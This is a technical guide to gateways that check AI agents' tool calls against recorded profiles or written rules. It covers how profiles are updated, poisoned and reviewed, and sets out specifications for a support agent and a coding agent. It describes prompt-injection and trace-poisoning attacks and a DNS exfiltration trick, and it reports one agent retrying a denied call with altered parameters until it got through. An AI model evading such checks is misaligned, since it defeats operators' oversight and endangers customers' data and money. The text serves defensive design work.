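Builders should include the embedding model's version in the lookup key for saved embeddings, or clear the saved embeddings when the model changes. Praetor's profiler saves each embedding on disk under the text it came from, to avoid embedding the same text twice. Dang doesn't mention storing the model's name with it. A profiler that looks up embeddings by text alone would reuse the old ones after a change of model. If both models produce 384 numbers per text, no error would appear, and the gateway would compare new embeddings with centroids computed from the old ones.

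Some changes happen without the operator's involvement. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that agents on the Model Context Protocol discover tools at runtime, and that no central authority verifies the tools' descriptions. A supplier can therefore add a parameter to `send_email` overnight. The operator should store a digest of the tool definitions, the system prompt and both models' versions with each profile. The gateway can then check these against the current ones at startup and whenever a tool list changes, and raise an alarm if they differ, before customers notice a problem.

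### What replacing a fifth of the tools did

To simulate drift, Dang replaced a random 20% of an agent's tools and kept the old profile. The BTFR rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. Updating the profile once with 350 human-approved sequences lowered it to 3.8%. Dang estimates the work at 90 seconds per sequence, or 8.75 hours in total.

The 24.0% figure depends heavily on which tools were replaced. For an agent with 15 tools, replacing 20% means replacing three. If all tools were equally likely to be used, a task that used three different tools would have a 52% chance of needing at least one of the replaced ones. The measured figure is less than half of that, so the replaced tools were probably ones the agent seldom needed. If `read_ticket` had been among them, nearly every task would have failed. An operator can get a better estimate than Dang's figure by counting the sessions in the corpus that use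 the tool about to change. Those tasks will all fail unless the agent can finish them another way.

Updating the profile for a change to one-fifth of the tools took 350 sequences, 70% as many as the 500 traces used to build the original profile. When the operator plans the change, it is better to record the new sessions in staging and release the new profile together with the new tools. If the operator waits for the gateway to halt calls, customers experience the failures in the meantime.

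### How an update works, and what one approval permits

In Praetor, a halted call joins a queue if a person reviews it and finds it legitimate. At the next scheduled run, such as overnight, the profiler treats the queued calls as additional traces and rebuilds only the states and transitions that the approved sequences lead to. The gateway keeps working during the update.

Dang leaves several details open, including whether the queue contains single calls or whole sessions. If the company adds `issue_refund` between reading a ticket and writing the summary, a long session can need five new transitions with a context width of three. If the queue holds only the halted call, the agent gets one step further each night, and the update takes up to five nights. The reviewer should instead approve the task, rerun it in staging without blocking, and add the complete trace to the profile.

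The minimum count creates another problem. If it applies to approved calls, one approval doesn't change the profile until there are two more like it. If it doesn't, the new guards are based on a single example, which the minimum count was supposed to prevent. Recording several varied staging sessions for each approved task avoids both problems.

The most serious problem is that the reviewer looks at only one call, but the update permits a whole class of calls. If the largest recorded refund on a transition is $80 and the reviewer approves one of $900, the guard will then accept any refund up to $945, for any customer. Text guards loosen in a similar way. In the earlier example with seven summaries, adding one approved summary 60 degrees from the centroid moves the centroid by about 7 degrees and widens the guard from about 27 degrees to about 57.

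An exception for one customer should therefore be a single-use approval that never reaches the profiler. For any other approval, the reviewer needs to see how it would change the profile as well as the call itself. A program can list the new transitions and the ranges that grew, then run every previously halted call through the new profile and show which ones would now pass. If a known attack would now pass, the update is too broad.

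Rebuilding only part of the profile saves little time. Compiling 500 traces takes 12 seconds, so 5,000 should take a few minutes. A full rebuild from the stored corpus is also easier to audit, because anyone with the same traces and settings can reproduce the result.

### Every update is also a way in

An attacker who can influence the traces can widen the permitted set without defeating the gateway. Dang notes that a patient attacker could feed the agent subtly malicious inputs during the first recording until the profile contains a sequence the attacker can use or a looser text guard. The minimum count offers little protection. At the default of three, an attacker needs only three recorded sessions, or 0.6% of a 500-trace corpus, to add a new path. Loosening a guard on an existing path takes only one session.

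Recording the agent's behavior on prepared prompts in isolation (clean-room profiling) keeps outsiders' text out of the corpus, but staged sessions may not resemble real ones. Prompt writers tend to write complete, polite requests, and test tools seldom time out or return half a record. The operator can make the sessions more realistic by measuring how often unusual cases occur in live traffic and writing new inputs that include them at the same rates. Copying live tickets into staging instead would bring in any text an attacker had put in them.

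The update procedure partly undoes this precaution. The original corpus comes from staging, but the queue contains live calls that the gateway halted, and attacks are most concentrated among those calls. Only the reviewer then prevents an attacker from changing the profile.

Treating a halted live call as only a suggestion for updating the profile is safer. Someone writes a clean ticket with the same legitimate purpose and runs the agent on it in staging. If the agent makes the same call, that is good evidence that the task requires it. If the agent makes the call only when it reads the original ticket, that ticket's text is probably the cause. This test takes more than 90 seconds per case, but one staged session can resolve a group of similar halts.

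### How carefully people review

Recent evidence on human approval is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

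Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that classifier the default. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so an employee protecting real customers may be more careful. But Anthropic also reports that actual users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are surely harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, but together with the experiment it suggests that many people have stopped reading the prompts.

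Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do, with some reports involving both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line.

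Asking people to set rules in advance did not help in Yan's experiment with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. That group's block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved most of the actions it was asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

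Unlike answering a prompt, reviewing a profile update doesn't hold up a task, and a specialist can do it. But a bad approval lasts until someone removes it, and 350 decisions make for a long session. If a reviewer caught malicious calls at the testers' average rate, a single attack in the queue would have an 86% chance of getting into the profile. A second reviewer working independently at the same rate would reduce that only to 75%.

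A few measures are likely to help more:

- **Give reviewers fewer and larger decisions.** Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of that difference arises because a plan can be unsuitable without being dangerous, but people evidently do read plans. A one-page description of how the profile will change is closer to a plan than 350 separate calls are.
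- **Keep sessions short.** The decline after 50 prompts is a reason to stop well before then.
- **Plant known attacks in the queue.** The share that reviewers catch is a direct measure of how much their approval is worth. A program must remove the planted calls before the profiler runs.
- **Let a model reject but not approve.** Dang suggests that a second language model could group halted calls and summarize them for the analyst. The attacker's text may mislead that model, so its summary shouldn't replace the actual parameter values. As an additional veto, it can do little harm beyond delaying a legitimate change.

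### Retire permissions that nobody uses

Dang's procedure only adds behavior, so after the tool-replacement test the profile would still have contained every transition for the removed tools. These transitions are harmless unless a supplier later registers a different tool under an old name, in which case the profile already permits calls to it. Old permissions for tools that still exist are a greater concern because an attacker can use a refund route that the company's own agent stopped using a year ago.

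*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents do better than research proposals at letting users update permissions over time, but that their constant prompts encourage people to grant too much. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had created standing permissions for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these permissions allow a whole programming language, which is nearly the same as allowing any command.

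When the operator removes a tool, the profiler can immediately delete every state that contains the tool's name, including states where the name appears only in the history. For other transitions, the gateway has to record when each was last used. Praetor's log lacks this information because it omits allowed calls, which is another reason to log them.

Disuse is weaker evidence than it seems. If a legitimate transition occurs independently in a share p of sessions, the chance that it is absent from n sessions is

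`(1 − p)^n`

A transition that one session in 1,000 needs has a 37% chance of going unused for 1,000 sessions and a 0.7% chance of going unused for 5,000. If an operator had 100 such transitions and removed every one unused in the last 1,000 sessions, about 37 that customers still need would be lost. A 90-day limit would also remove the year-end closing procedure, which runs only once a year, and probably the steps for handling a data breach, which the agent needs rarely but urgently.

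The gateway should therefore retire unused transitions in stages. It first marks an unused transition but keeps allowing it. After a longer period, it holds calls on that transition for a person to review, and it deletes the transition only if nobody has needed it for a full year. Operators can exempt emergency procedures by name. Ranges need the same treatment, because one old $900 refund would otherwise keep the upper limit at $945 indefinitely. The profiler can recompute each guard without examples older than a set age and show the operator which recent calls the narrower guard would have halted.

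Attackers can also keep an old but permitted transition from being retired by sending a ticket every month that triggers it. Before renewing a transition, the review should check who used it and for what purpose.

### Let a model propose the changes

If people review poorly and updates take hours, there is a case for automating the updates. In two recent systems, a language model proposes rules and a deterministic program decides whether to admit them. Both systems use written rules, not a profile of recorded sequences.

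*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes each proposed call with a fixed set of records that take a limited number of values. One record, for example, gives the source of an argument. A language model fills in the records that require reading text, and ordinary code fills in the rest. The rules refer only to these records. Some rules limit a task to the tools it needs, some forbid an action in every task, and some require a condition such as prior approval.

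Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from tool specifications, harmless sessions and attacks that got through. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for a counterexample to each security requirement:

`valid(record) and rules(record, decision) and not requirement(record, decision)`

Suppose the requirement is that no email goes to an address taken from untrusted text, and the draft rule allows `send_email` whenever the task involves email. Z3 finds a counterexample in which the task involves email, the address is untrusted and the rule allows the call. The model must then revise the rule. When no counterexample remains for any requirement, administrators confirm the rules and the system freezes them. The proof covers only the written requirements and assumes that the records are correct. If the model labels an outsider's address as the user's own, a correct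 rule will still let the email through.

On the test half of AgentDyn, no more than 0.7% of attacks succeeded with ActGov, and on AgentDojo none did. Without a defense, between 3.1% and 11.1% succeeded, so the attacks were not especially strong. ActGov's effect on task completion varied widely. On AgentDyn, an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7% of unattacked tasks without ActGov and 60.0% with it, while three other models lost at most 3.4 percentage points. On AgentDojo, the losses were 4 to 14 points.

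Those results relied on ten rounds of refinement with human review. Zhang and colleagues also tested five rounds without review, using half the training data. The rate of successful attacks stayed at or below 0.7%, but the DeepSeek agent completed only 53.3% of tasks. When two other models wrote the rules, it completed 31.7% and 28.3%. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human review. It does suggest that a weaker rule writer mainly reduces how many legitimate tasks the agent completes.

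ActGov doesn't solve concept drift either. The same agent completed 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with rules built for AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with rules built for AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case. When the tasks change, an agent under such a system fails most of them until someone runs the refinement again.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep learning after deployment. The system reduces each event to a fixed set of fields, such as the actor, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. After each round, it receives the correct decision for some of the events. A language model then proposes up to 30 sets of changes, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A program rejects any set that is malformed or contains two rules that could give opposite answers for the same event. Among the remaining sets,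 the system looks for the best balance between correcting past mistakes and preserving decisions that were already right.

A rule that passes has no effect until enough evidence supports it. At the default settings, it needs 13 supporting cases if none contradict it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do. Later contradictions can deactivate it, so VEPA can withdraw permissions as well as grant them.

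The default is too lenient for a security gateway. It requires only that the median estimate of the rule's error rate be below 5%. Under the system's own statistical model, the probability that the true rate exceeds 5% after s supporting cases and no contradictions is

`0.95^(s+1)`

which is 49% for 13 cases. Bringing it below 5% takes 58. Nguyen and colleagues make this threshold adjustable. They also acknowledge that the system may count the same cases that inspired a rule as evidence for it, which makes the estimate optimistic.

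On a mixed stream from three benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86, averaged over the two decisions (allow and refuse), on the events its active rules covered. The best alternative reached about 0.80. After VEPA's updates, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for the other methods. Removing the program that checks proposed rules lowered F1 over the whole stream by 0.13, so the check is clearly worthwhile. Removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. Because the benchmarks contain about as many safe cases as unsafe ones, an F1 of 0.86 means that roughly one decision in seven was wrong, which is far too many for a gateway to rely on these decisions alone.

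VEPA also needs someone to supply the correct decisions. When the researchers reversed 10% of these decisions at random, F1 fell only to 0.81. Human errors are unlikely to be random, though, because people who click through prompts err almost entirely toward approval. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. Attackers can also corrupt security policies that update themselves, as Noor and Jiang (2026) showed in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*.

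The most useful idea for a profile comes from ActGov, which instructs its rule-writing model to use evidence from attacks only to restrict what the agent can do. The model may not follow this instruction, so a builder should enforce it in code. Zhang and colleagues note that Progent, an earlier system of per-tool rules, already uses a solver to determine whether an update narrows or widens the set of permitted calls.

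A program can compare the old and new profiles by following them together from the start state and reporting every reachable transition that only the new one has. It then compares the numeric ranges and lists on the shared transitions. Text guards are harder to compare exactly, so any change to one should count as widening the profile. Changes that only narrow the profile can take effect automatically once they pass the tests for false blocks, but a person must approve any change that widens it.

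### Switch profiles while sessions are open

If the gateway replaces an old profile with a new one piece by piece while an agent is halfway through a ticket, it can allow a call that neither version permits. Suppose the old profile allows refunds of up to $84 after the agent reads a ticket, and the new one allows up to $200 but only after a manager approves. A gateway that checks the preceding step against the old profile and the amount against the new one would allow a $200 refund without approval.

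*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid such mixtures when an agent's plan changes during execution. Exactly one version of the rules is active at any time. A single indivisible step closes the old version and activates the new one, so the runtime judges each overlapping call entirely under one or the other. If a call has gone through since the runtime computed the new rules, the runtime discards them and computes them again. The researchers checked the main parts of this protocol with the proof software Lean.

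Praetor's gateway can do something similar by loading the new profile completely into memory and then switching a single reference to it. Each call must read that reference once and use the same version for its transition, its guards and its next state. The log entry should include the version's digest, or an auditor won't be able to tell later why the gateway allowed a call. The profiler should also record which version an update started from. Otherwise, two people who prepare updates on the same day can overwrite each other's work, and a permission that one of them removed may return.

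Open sessions can either finish under the old profile or move to the new one. Letting them finish is simpler and causes no false blocks, and a second profile takes less than 1 MB of memory. Letting them finish suits updates that only add behavior. If the update removes a dangerous permission, sessions under the old profile keep it, so the operator should move them immediately. The gateway can look up each session's current state in the new profile. If the state no longer exists there, the gateway should end the session and hand the task to a person, because returning the session to the start state would erase its history.

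Before switching to an updated profile, the gateway can check live calls against both the old and new profiles while enforcing only the old one. The calls for which the two profiles give different results show what the update will change in practice, and there should be few enough for a person to read.

To allow rollback, the operator should keep each earlier profile with its matching embedding model and tool definitions, since a profile restored without them may halt nearly every tool call. Restoring an old profile also restores permissions that the operator has since retired. A list of withdrawn versions that the gateway will not load prevents an intruder from reinstating a profile with a known weakness.

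Restoring an earlier profile doesn't undo what the agent did under the faulty one. In Zheng, Song and colleagues' example, an agent buying one laptop for a school authorizes payment to a supplier, then returns to an earlier checkpoint. If its record of approvals and payments were also rolled back, it could pay a second supplier. Spending totals, used approvals and withdrawn consents must therefore stay outside the profile, so that a rollback doesn't change them.

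## Choose settings when the requirements conflict

Three settings determine how strict a profile like Praetor's is: the context width w, the minimum count for keeping a state, and the slack in the parameter guards. A stricter setting lets fewer attacks through but causes more legitimate tasks to fail. Dang measured this tradeoff most fully for the context width.

### Context width

| Context width | ASR for attacks that open with three normal calls | ASR across all attack families | BTFR |
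|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% | not reported |
| 2 | 45% | 8.5% | not reported |
| 3 | 0% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | not reported | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | not reported | 2.0% | 7.1% |

The BTFR rises because a longer history divides the same recorded calls among more states. Suppose a step occurs eight times in the corpus, twice after each of four different histories. A profile that distinguishes the histories has two examples of each version of the step instead of eight examples of a single step, so a minimum count of three removes all four versions.

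The 0% at w = 3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks' opening is exactly as long as the default window. A profile with w = 2 allows the malicious fourth call only if a recording contains the same four tool names in a row, anywhere in a session. With w = 3, a state that holds only three names can occur only after the third call of a session, so the profile allows the fourth call only if a recorded session began with those four names. The drop from 45% to 0% therefore suggests that many of the attacks repeated calls from later in a recorded session, but none repeated the beginning of one.

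After a fourth normal call, a profile with w = 3 no longer distinguishes how long the session has run, and an attacker may regain the advantage that three calls gave at w = 2. Testers should repeat the attacks with openings of four to ten calls before they settle on a width. They should also check how the test defines success. Only 94% of such attacks succeeded without a gateway, so the 100% at w = 1 is probably the share of attacks that the profile would have permitted, not the share that ran.

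Research on system calls suggests a more systematic way to choose the window width. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* looks for the shortest sequence in each attack that never occurs in normal data, because a detector with a window shorter than that sequence cannot recognize it. A window of two calls was enough for most of the attacks, but one attack required six, and windows longer than seven added little.

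A transition in Praetor's profile covers w + 2 tool names: the next tool, the current one and the w before it. A builder can list the sequences that must never run, find the shortest part of each that is missing from the corpus, and set w to the length of the longest of these parts minus two. If one sequence needs a much larger w than the others, a written rule against it will cause fewer false blocks than a larger w for every call.

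The costs of attacks and failures also matter. Going from w = 3 to w = 5 lowered the ASR by 0.2 percentage points, which may be chance, and raised the BTFR by 5.1 points. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack and each failed task costs $5 of staff time. The wider setting then adds about $0.26 per task in failures. It pays for itself only if

`0.0001 × 0.002 × cost of a successful attack > 0.051 × $5`

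which requires an average loss of about $1.3 million per successful attack.

### Minimum count and guard width

Dang reports that a higher minimum count lowers the ASR and increases false blocks, but gives no figures. The effect on legitimate work can be calculated. If one session in 200 needs a certain step, a corpus of 500 traces has a 92% chance of containing it often enough to meet a minimum count of one, 46% for three and 11% for five. With 5,000 traces, the step almost certainly meets all three minimums.

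A fixed minimum count becomes more lenient as the corpus grows. Three sessions are 0.6% of 500 traces but only 0.06% of 5,000, so the larger profile keeps steps that are ten times as rare. This may be why the ASR was slightly higher with the larger corpus. An operator with 5,000 traces can raise the minimum to ten for transitions that lead to payments or outgoing messages, and the step that one session in 200 needs would still almost certainly pass.

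Wider guards reduce false blocks but admit more attacks. Raising the numeric slack from 5% to 20% would increase the refund limit from $84 to $96. For the seven summaries in the earlier example, raising the text slack from 0.05 to 0.10 would widen the guard from about 27 degrees to about 33.

Praetor applies the same slack to every numeric parameter, even though an excessive refund loses money and loading too many messages only wastes a little time. A builder should set the slack to zero for amounts of money and allow more for harmless quantities.

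The tasks and attacks used to choose settings should not appear in the final test. Dang selected w = 3 using the same scenarios as the main results, so the 2.2% is probably a little optimistic.

### Check whether the agent is predictable enough

No setting makes up for an agent whose work varies too much. With the same method and 500 traces, Praetor's results differed widely by agent:

| Agent | Tools | ASR, all families | ASR, indirect injection | ASR, multi-step exfiltration |
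|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Operating-system automation | 45 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Travel planner | 32 | 8.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Research agent | 64 | 12.6% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

The number of tools alone doesn't explain the pattern. The travel planner has fewer tools than the automation agent but was more than twice as vulnerable, probably because trips can be planned in many orders. Praetor did about as well on the research agent as Aegis did on the structured workflows. Dang gives no BTFR for the travel planner or the research agent, but it was probably higher for them too.

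An operator can check predictability before building anything, because the check needs only a log of tool names. Put the recorded sessions in random order and divide them into blocks of 100. For each block, count the sessions with at least one transition that no earlier block contains. The counts might look like this for two imaginary agents:

| Sessions | Ticket agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
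| 101–200 | 31 | 90 |
| 201–300 | 16 | 84 |
| 301–400 | 8 | 81 |
| 401–500 | 4 | 79 |

The last count is a rough estimate of how many live sessions in 100 the gateway would interrupt, before pruning and parameter guards add more. For the ticket agent, the count is low and still falling, so recording more sessions is worthwhile. The general assistant would need far more traces than anyone is likely to collect. A reasonable cutoff is 10 sessions in 100 after the first 500, above which a profile shouldn't be the main control.

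Repeating the count at several context widths shows whether the agent varies in its single steps or only in its longer routines. If new transitions become rare at w = 1 but not at w = 3, the single steps are regular but the longer routines are not, and a narrow profile with a few written rules may work. The operator should also count transitions into consequential tools separately. For example, a research agent may search in any order but always publish after the same review step, and a gateway could enforce only that step.

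### Write rules for each tool

Operators can instead limit less predictable agents with rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway that checks each call against rules for its tool and parameters, and halts any call that no rule allows. One rule might allow `read_emails` only for the latest 20 messages, and another might allow `send_slack_msg` only to a named person. People can write the rules, or a language model can derive them from the user's request and revise them as the agent works.

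Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes rules that permit reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver finds that these rules widen the policy, so they need approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, and this narrower rule takes effect automatically. If another email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the model may wrongly propose a rule that permits `send_email`. That rule would also widen the policy, so the approver can refuse it.

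On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the ASR from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of updates widened the policy. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the ASR for indirect injection from 70.3% to 3.9%, close to Praetor's 4.0% on that benchmark's structured scenarios. These tests approved every widening automatically, so the low rates reflect how rarely the model proposed a harmful rule and don't measure how well the approval step works. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies, no attack succeeded.

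*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. It also warns that malicious tool results could lead to an update that relaxes the rules. The approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses such updates.

### Plan before reading outside text

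CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's steps before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. It uses two language models, as Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA*. One turns the user's request into a program of tool calls. The other extracts values from emails and web pages but cannot change the program. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record against the tool's rules before running a call. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a step, but the invoice can still supply a false account number, which only those rules could stop.

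This design works poorly when the agent must read something before it can know what to do. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defense, reports that CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that nearly all defenses with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks also struggled on its tasks.

Girrens and Wang isolated the effect of checking where values come from by adding these checks to their own agent, which also plans first. Without the checks, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody attacked it, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. The checks stopped those four attacks but reduced completion to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks required passing outside data to a consequential tool, as when an agent pays the amount on a bill.

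### Read the published comparison with care

*Agent-Sentry* compares its own system with Progent and CaMeL. Both versions of Agent-Sentry in this table faced sessions they had not trained on:

| System | Developers' benchmark: attacks blocked | Developers' benchmark: benign sessions allowed | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: attacks blocked | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: benign sessions allowed | Seconds per session |
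|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry, handwritten detectors | 95.3% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 87.1% | 5.5 |
| Progent | 97.7% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | not tested | not tested | 99.3% | 31.0% | 26.6 |

The comparison comes from a competitor, and its setup matters. The researchers gave Progent one fixed policy per agent. They wrote three of the seven policies themselves and updated the lists of allowed values from benign sessions. They did not have a model write a policy for each request, which is the feature meant to handle a value that is right in one task and wrong in another. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), another comparison, had a model write Progent's policies but left policy updates off, the default in the released test software.

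CaMeL's 31.0% is also hard to interpret. It ran live with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that had to write a correct program for each task, while the other systems judged recordings of tasks that an agent had already completed. Some of CaMeL's failures may therefore be the model's mistakes rather than blocked calls.

The table still gives some guidance. On the original tasks, Progent allowed more legitimate work than either version of Agent-Sentry but stopped fewer attacks. CaMeL suits work where a successful attack would do serious harm and users can state the whole task in advance. A learned profile suits an agent that does the same job repeatedly.

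### Combine defenses

Running Praetor and Aegis together reduced the ASR in the structured workflows to 0.8%, from 2.2% with Praetor alone. Aegis let through 36% of the attacks that passed Praetor, whereas by itself it let through about 16% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. At the 16% rate, the combined ASR would have been about 0.4%. Attacks that fit the profile probably also tend to have ordinary-looking parameter values, so multiplying two suppliers' miss rates gives too optimistic a result.

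False blocks also add up, and Dang reports no BTFR for the combination. In its developers' own test, Aegis flagged 1.2% of benign calls. At that rate, about 3.6% of three-call tickets would contain a flagged call, in addition to the tasks that fail because of Praetor. The operator would have to switch off patterns that don't suit the agent.

Dang also tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter text before the agent reads it. With PromptArmor alone, 1.5% of direct injections succeeded, but so did 75.0% of multi-step exfiltration attempts, so such a filter can complement a gateway but can't replace one. A more resistant model also helps. In tests by Shi and colleagues, 6.8% of attacks on an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without a gateway, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

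### Other conflicts between the requirements

Checking where data came from is difficult without changing the agent. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attempts it with a gate that connects to the software around a coding agent, records fragments of what the agent reads, and looks for them in later calls that send data out. However, legitimate work also copies text, and the gate denied calls in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. In one attack scenario, the agent retried a denied call with different parameters and got through. The surrounding software also limits what the gate can do. It could block calls in DeepSeek Harness but only record them in OpenCode.

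Checking tool calls against the user's intent slows the gateway. The gateway in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares each call's parameters with what the user asked for. Its median decision time is 63.6 ms and its 95th percentile is 242.2 ms, excluding the model call that extracts the user's intent. Praetor's median is 2.2 ms.

| Conflict | What makes it hard | A workable compromise |
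|---|---|---|
| Provenance and an unchanged agent | Asking the model for its sources changes the prompt. Matching copied text misses rewritten values and halts legitimate copying. | Trace only recipients, accounts and outgoing data, and have tools look up what they can themselves. |
| Intent checks and a short delay | Comparing each call with the request takes much longer than a table lookup. | Check intent only before actions that nobody can undo. |
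| Complete logging and speed | Every call waits for the disk. | Write entries for consequential calls before they run, and group entries for harmless reads. |
| Complete logging and privacy | The log fills with customers' messages. | Encrypt each entry's content under its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. |
| Quick updates and a clean profile | Halted live calls may come from attackers, but staging tests take time. | Approve urgent calls for a single use, and change the profile only after a clean rerun in staging. |

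If the gateway writes log entries for harmless reads in batches, a crash can lose the latest entries. That loss is acceptable for opening a help page but not for reading customer records, because an investigator may later need to trace those reads.

### A specification for the customer-service agent

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 tickets a day and staff can finish ten wrongly halted tickets a day by hand. The BTFR must then be at most 0.5%. Two failures in 1,500 test tasks would meet this limit, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is just under 0.5%. If one ticket in 10,000 contains an attack, an attack arrives about every five days, so nearly all halted tickets will be legitimate.

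The operator records 5,000 sessions in staging and sets w = 3. The operator sets the minimum count to three for most transitions and ten for transitions into `send_email` and `issue_refund`. The email tool accepts a ticket number instead of an address. A person approves any refund above $80. If ordinary refunds total about $3,000 a day, a written cap of $4,000 limits one day's losses even if every guard fails.

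| Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The gateway halts every call without a transition and every malformed call. |
| Attacks | None of 370 attacks written to follow permitted paths sends data to an outsider or exceeds a refund limit. |
| Lost work | At most 2 of 1,500 live staging tasks fail because of the gateway. |
| Delay | At twice the usual peak load, 95% of calls wait at most 30 ms and 99% at most 60 ms. |
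| Log | The log contains every call, and testers can't remove an entry more than one minute old without detection. |
| Integration | The prompt and model stay unchanged, and no tool call succeeds while the gateway is stopped. |
| Updates | No known attack passes under a new profile that the old one halted, and reviewers catch at least 45 of 50 planted attacks. |

With no successes in 370 attacks, the upper limit for the ASR is about 1%. The delay limits allow enough time to run Praetor and Aegis and to check a long email in pieces. The combination must also meet the limit on lost work. At a false-flag rate of 1.2% per call, Aegis would wrongly flag about 70 tickets a day, so the combination would fail that limit until the operator adjusted Aegis's patterns.

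### A specification for a coding agent with a shell

A coding agent shouldn't rely on a profile alone, mainly because the tool name `run_shell` shows almost nothing about what a command does. The commands also vary from task to task, so a text guard is either too loose to stop attacks or too tight to allow the work. False blocks are more damaging in long tasks. If each task has 160 calls and the agent never recovers from a false block, the gateway can falsely block only about one call in 7,900 to keep the resulting task failures to 2%.

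Written rules suit this agent better because they can require a test before a release without listing every route to the release. In 152 labeled runs, the rule checker in *VIGIL* found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Such rules still miss what scripts do, so the main controls should be a sandbox without passwords, a restricted network, and system-call checks like those in Tether. A small profile can cover the few remote actions, such as opening a request to merge code.

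The network restrictions must also cover less obvious routes, such as DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a maintenance document that tells the agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public DNS record. The value is actually the server's password, and whoever controls the domain can read it.

| Requirement | Pass mark |
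|---|---|
| Confinement | In 370 attacks using direct commands, scripts and DNS, no data reaches a destination outside the approved list. |
| Secrets | A search of the sandbox finds no working password or access key. |
| Remote actions | The agent can write only to its own branch of the code, and a person merges it. Each approval covers one exact call and expires after ten minutes. |
| Lost work | Over 400 tasks run with and without the controls, the upper limit for the drop in completion is 5 percentage points. |
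| Delay | The controls add at most 0.5 seconds per command, or 80 seconds over 160 commands. |
| Log | A separate machine records every command, program, network request and file change. |
| Failure | If the sandbox or its monitoring stops, no further command runs. |

Suppose 12 tasks fail only with the controls and 4 fail only without them. The drop would be 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 4, so the system would meet the limit on lost work. This limit is much looser than the one for customer service because a developer is usually available to help when the agent gets stuck. The approval rule is stricter than the default in AGATE, which allows three uses within 30 minutes.

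None of these controls reliably detects harmful code that the agent writes into a file it is allowed to edit, so the person who merges the branch must read the changes. The operator should test that review with planted faults, as for profile updates.
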